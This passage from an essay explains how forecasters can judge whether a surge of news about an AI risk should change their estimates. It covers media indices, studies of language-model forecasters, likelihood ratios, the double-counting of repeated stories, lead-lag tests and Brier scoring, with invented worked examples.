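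To check the software, students read 12,009 articles and judged whether each one discussed uncertainty about economic policy. An index based on their judgements had a correlation of 0.86 with the software's index in quarterly data. Separate indices for the more Republican and more Democratic newspapers had a correlation of 0.92 with each other. These are good checks on how well the index measures newspaper coverage, but they don't test whether the newspapers were right.

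The VIX, which uses option prices to measure how much investors expect share prices to swing, provides a better test of that. Its correlation with the news count was 0.58, and rose to 0.73 when Baker and colleagues replaced their policy search terms with phrases about the stock market. A count agrees better with an outside measure if its search terms describe the same thing, which is a good reason not to compare a general count of "AI risk" stories with any single harm.

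Narrow search terms also keep out stories that are prominent but irrelevant. Newspapers published more than 8,000 articles about the partial US government shutdowns of 1995–96, but only 1 per cent mentioned both the economy and uncertainty, so the index barely moved. The index's main weakness is that it rarely picks up good news, since only 5 per cent of the articles that students judged relevant were mainly about uncertainty falling.

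The index in *Measuring Geopolitical Risk* (Caldara and Iacoviello, 2022) is closer to AI risk because it separates acts, such as invasions, from threats. It measures the share of newspaper articles since 1900 that are about war, terrorism and international tension. Its yearly level has a correlation of 0.82 with deaths from conflict and terrorism worldwide, but the two world wars account for much of that correlation, and the relationship weakens after the 1950s.

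Coverage of acts matched deaths much better than coverage of threats did, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.46. Some of that gap exists because real threats don't always lead to deaths. The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 produced one of the largest jumps in threat coverage since 1900 but no war, and few people would call it a false alarm. Stories about AI and extinction are nearly all about threats, so they are the kind of coverage that is harder to check. Caldara and Iacoviello also found that their index stayed higher after the terrorist attacks of September 2001, and they leave open whether the danger had grown or people had only become more aware of it.

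### Does news help AI forecasters?

Researchers can ask a language model the same question with and without the news, which is hard to do with people who have already seen the headlines. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) compared forecasts from models that had news articles, current prices from the prediction market Kalshi, both or neither. Models with both did best and models with neither did worst, but models with only the prices did almost as well on average as those with both. Adding news mainly made the quality of their forecasts more consistent. The prices probably already reflected most of the relevant information in the articles. A human forecaster who starts from a recent, well-informed estimate should likewise expect it to partly reflect widely reported news already.

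News can also make forecasts worse. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) gave models up to ten news snippets that predated each question. Their forecasts improved in finance and sport but got worse in entertainment and technology, apparently because the models gave too much weight to recent events and noise. The technology result is the worrying one for forecasting AI risk, but it is tentative. The accuracy scores in several other categories are all multiples of 4 per cent, which suggests about 25 questions in each, so luck could explain some of the differences.

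The most important factor may be whether the news already contains the answer. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), the forecasting model EF-8B was right 86 to 94 per cent of the time when the articles it received mentioned the correct answer, and 26 to 33 per cent of the time when they didn't. Part of that gap may exist because questions whose answers appear in the news are easier. Either way, success on such questions is weak evidence of success at forecasting unprecedented events, where forecasters can't know that any article contains the answer.

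Some of the apparent benefit of news may come from accidental leaks of later information. A search tool restricted to old articles can still return a page that someone updated after the event. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) estimated that about 1.65 per cent of search results leaked later knowledge in this way. If a model reads 20 results per question and leaks are spread at random, about 28 per cent of questions would include at least one leak.

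Asking a language model for a second opinion doesn't solve the problem of shared sources. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of AI models with those of people on the forecasting site Metaculus before ChatGPT came out, and found a correlation of 0.87 between their biases. It suggests that the models learned these biases from the same media and public debate that shaped the human forecasts. If a forecaster and a chatbot both give higher estimates of risk after a month of alarming stories, their estimates are closer to one opinion than to two independent ones.

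*The Corroboration Illusion* (2026), a paper on how extra news can make AI forecasts less accurate, includes a prompt telling models that coverage of a possibility "is not evidence that it will happen". This is a sensible correction for a model that gives news too much weight, but it goes slightly too far. Coverage is usually weak evidence, and it is useful to estimate how weak.

### The update rule

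A likelihood ratio answers that question. It is the probability of seeing a signal if a claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Mueller and Rauh's civil war warnings had a likelihood ratio of about 4, because they appeared before 80 per cent of outbreaks and in 20 per cent of other years. To use the ratio, a forecaster converts a probability into odds and multiplies:

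odds = probability ÷ (1 − probability)

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A ratio of 1 changes nothing, however dramatic the signal is.

In an example with invented numbers, a forecaster starts with a 20 per cent probability, or odds of 0.25, that losses from voice-cloning fraud will be at least 50 per cent higher this year than last. Stories about this kind of fraud then triple in a month. In one version, the increase starts when several banks publish new measurements of their customers' losses, and in the other, when a well-known executive declares that voice cloning is out of control.

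| | Banks publish measurements | Executive makes a statement |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of such a wave if losses will rise that much | 60% | 30% |
| Chance of such a wave if they won't | 10% | 25% |
| Likelihood ratio | 6 | 1.2 |
| New odds | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| New probability | 60% | 23% |

The same number of stories raises the forecast by 40 percentage points when they report alarming figures from banks and by 3 when they report alarming statements from executives. This is because banks are much more likely to report alarming figures in a year when losses are soaring, whereas executives make alarming statements in most years.

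In the first column, the measurements account for nearly all of the change in the forecast. Once the forecaster has read them, the tripling of stories should barely move the forecast further, since newspapers would have covered figures like these whether or not the rest of the year turned out as badly. A statement can deserve a higher ratio if the speaker has private information, as an executive whose company processes millions of payments may. The ratio should depend on that information, not on how famous the executive is.

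A lack of news is also evidence, but only if someone would have reported the problem had it existed. If banks would publish alarming figures 60 per cent of the time when losses were soaring and 10 per cent of the time otherwise, a month in which they could have published but didn't has a likelihood ratio of 0.4 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.44. That would lower the probability of soaring losses from 20 to 10 per cent. If no bank measures these losses, the lack of stories is almost no evidence at all.

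Sometimes a forecaster knows only that coverage has been rising for years. The record of earlier public problems suggests that coverage has about a 60 per cent chance of correctly showing whether a problem is getting better or worse. If coverage is equally reliable in both directions, the likelihood ratio is 0.6 ÷ 0.4, or 1.5, which would raise the forecaster's probability that the problem is getting worse from 50 to 60 per cent. The ratio for rising alarm is probably a little lower, because newspapers report bad news more readily than good. For extinction and other catastrophes that have never happened, the chance that coverage shows the direction correctly is close to even, so the ratio is close to 1.

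### Fifty stories from one source

The easiest way to misuse the rule is to apply it once per article, even when the articles all report the same statement. Suppose the executive's statement leads to 50 stories, and the forecaster gives each one a likelihood ratio of 1.2. Multiplied together, those ratios come to about 9,100, which raises the odds from 0.25 to nearly 2,300 and the probability from 20 per cent to more than 99.9 per cent.

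A forecaster can multiply likelihood ratios only when each new piece of evidence would still be more probable if the claim were true, given everything already known. Once the executive has spoken, the other 49 newspapers will repeat the remark whether or not fraud is soaring. Each of their stories therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1, and the probability should stay at 23 per cent.

Real cases are often in between. If five of the 50 newspapers had interviewed different banks and victims, and each investigation justified a separate ratio of 1.2, the combined ratio would be about 2.5 and the probability 38 per cent. Even that could be too high if all five reporters found the victims through the same campaign group. Counting the original documents, datasets and witnesses behind a wave of coverage is slower than counting articles, but it avoids most of the error.

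### Testing whether coverage comes first

With enough data, a forecaster can measure the value of coverage instead of guessing it. The lead-lag test asks whether past coverage improves the prediction of an indicator beyond what the indicator's own past already provides. It compares two equations:

this month's indicator = a + b × last month's indicator

this month's indicator = a + b × last month's indicator + c × last month's coverage

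The forecaster fits two models to older data, one using only the indicator's past values and one that also uses news coverage, then tests both on later months. Coverage passes if including it makes the predictions clearly more accurate. Both models include the indicator's past values because coverage and an indicator such as fraud will look related if both have been growing for years, even if coverage adds no predictive information.

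Economists call this a Granger causality test, although it tests prediction rather than causation. Coverage can pass because publicity leads more victims to come forward, as it did with street violence in the Netherlands. Coverage then predicts reports of harm rather than harm itself. The test is also worthless if the indicator is drawn from news stories, as the OECD's incident count is.

Flu Trends shows how much data the test needs. In the first 30 weeks after Google's 2013 update, a model based on past official figures and the time of year had an average error of 0.233 percentage points. When Lazer and colleagues added Google's estimates and recent errors to the model, its average error fell to 0.085. Even with an improvement that large, 30 weeks were too few to rule out luck. Lazer and colleagues could rule it out only by pooling results from different regions, which gave them 150 observations.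 The result also shows that a badly flawed signal can still be useful when combined with official figures.

AI series are short. About 48 months have passed since ChatGPT came out, and the OECD's change of method in November 2024 splits its series roughly in half. As a rule of thumb, two unrelated series of n months will show a correlation stronger than 2 ÷ √n about one time in twenty. That threshold is about 0.29 for 48 months and 0.41 for 24. It should be higher, because neighbouring months tend to resemble each other and so provide less information than the same number of independent months. With so little data, a modest but real relationship could easily go undetected.

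Trying many combinations creates the opposite problem of finding links that aren't there. Testing 14 themes of AI coverage at delays of one to six months would take 84 tests, and about four would appear to succeed by luck. Extinction risk has too little data for this test for now, with only two big waves of coverage and four rounds of the main survey of researchers. California's record of self-driving collisions is one of the few monthly AI series long and independent enough to try.

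### A procedure, in order

A forecaster who notices a surge of stories about an AI risk can work through these steps. The example is again voice-cloning fraud, and the figures are invented.

1. **Name the quantity.** "AI fraud is getting worse" can't be checked. "Reported losses will be at least 50 per cent higher this year than last" can. Write down a starting probability, if possible from past growth, before reading more of the coverage.
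2. **Trace the trigger.** Follow the earliest stories back to a dataset, an event or a person, and ask what anyone knows now that they didn't know a month ago. The September 2026 wave of extinction stories, for example, began with a resignation and not a new measurement.
3. **Use shares.** If fraud stories rose from 40 to 120 a month while all AI stories rose from 4,000 to 8,000, the share went from 1 to 1.5 per cent, so half of the growth factor of three has gone. Use the same outlets throughout, and keep an eye on the count as well.
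4. **Adjust for exposure.** If the question is about harm per use, divide by use. If it is about total harm, growth in use is part of the answer. Should attempted scams double while the proportion that succeed falls by a quarter, losses would rise by half, provided the average loss stayed the same.
5. **Find an independent indicator.** Bank reimbursements and victims' complaints are candidates here. Check whether the rules for recording them have changed. A good indicator should count for far more than the coverage, and if there isn't one, the update should stay small.
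6. **Set the update.** Estimate how probable the signal would be if the claim were true and if it were false, and apply the ratio once per independent source. Then try other ratios. Halving the banks' ratio of 6 gives a probability of 43 per cent and doubling it gives 75, which is a more honest answer than 60 alone.
7. **Record it.** Note the date, the old and new probabilities, the source and the reason for the ratio. When the same bank figures reappear three months later in a documentary or a parliamentary hearing, the note will stop the forecaster from counting them again.
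8. **Score it.** When the answer is known, score both the old forecast and the new one.

The Brier score, a common way to score forecasts, squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting an event that happened as 1 and one that didn't as 0, so lower scores are better. Moving from 20 to 60 per cent would improve the score from 0.64 to 0.16 if losses did rise by half, and worsen it from 0.04 to 0.36 if they didn't. One result proves little, but after 30 or 40 questions a forecaster can see whether reacting to the news has helped and whether the ratios were too large.

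Nobody can score a forecast of extinction this way, but a forecaster can score related questions that will be resolved soon, such as how long a task the best AI model will be able to complete by December, or whether a company will report losing control of an AI system. Someone who regularly overreacts to headlines on those questions probably overreacts on extinction too.

### Questions that coverage answers better

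Hundreds of agenda-setting studies have found that heavy news coverage makes an issue seem important to the public. A wave of stories should therefore move a forecast of next month's polls much more than a forecast of harm, since it can be weak evidence about the danger itself. Coverage is a less reliable guide to how long the worry will last. American concern about extinction from AI was slightly lower in November 2023 than in April, despite the coverage in between.

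Caldara and Iacoviello intended their index to capture tensions as the press, the public, investors and officials perceive them. The uncertainty over whether danger or awareness rose after 2001 is therefore a serious problem for forecasting wars but a minor one for forecasting how businesses will behave. In their American data, business investment had fallen by about 1.5 per cent a year after a large jump in the index, and threats alone were enough to reduce investment.

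There is less evidence on legislation, but the reasoning is similar. Politicians respond to what voters and journalists ask them about, so a wave of coverage should raise the chance of hearings and new bills. Whether a bill becomes law also depends on votes, lobbying and whoever has to sign it. California's governor, for example, vetoed an AI safety bill the year after the first wave of extinction coverage.

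The executive's statement about voice cloning had a likelihood ratio of 1.2 for a large rise in fraud losses. A ratio of 4 might be reasonable for a parliamentary committee holding a hearing on voice cloning within three months. If both forecasts started at 20 per cent, the statement would raise the chance of a hearing to 50 per cent, but the chance of a large rise in losses to only 23 per cent.
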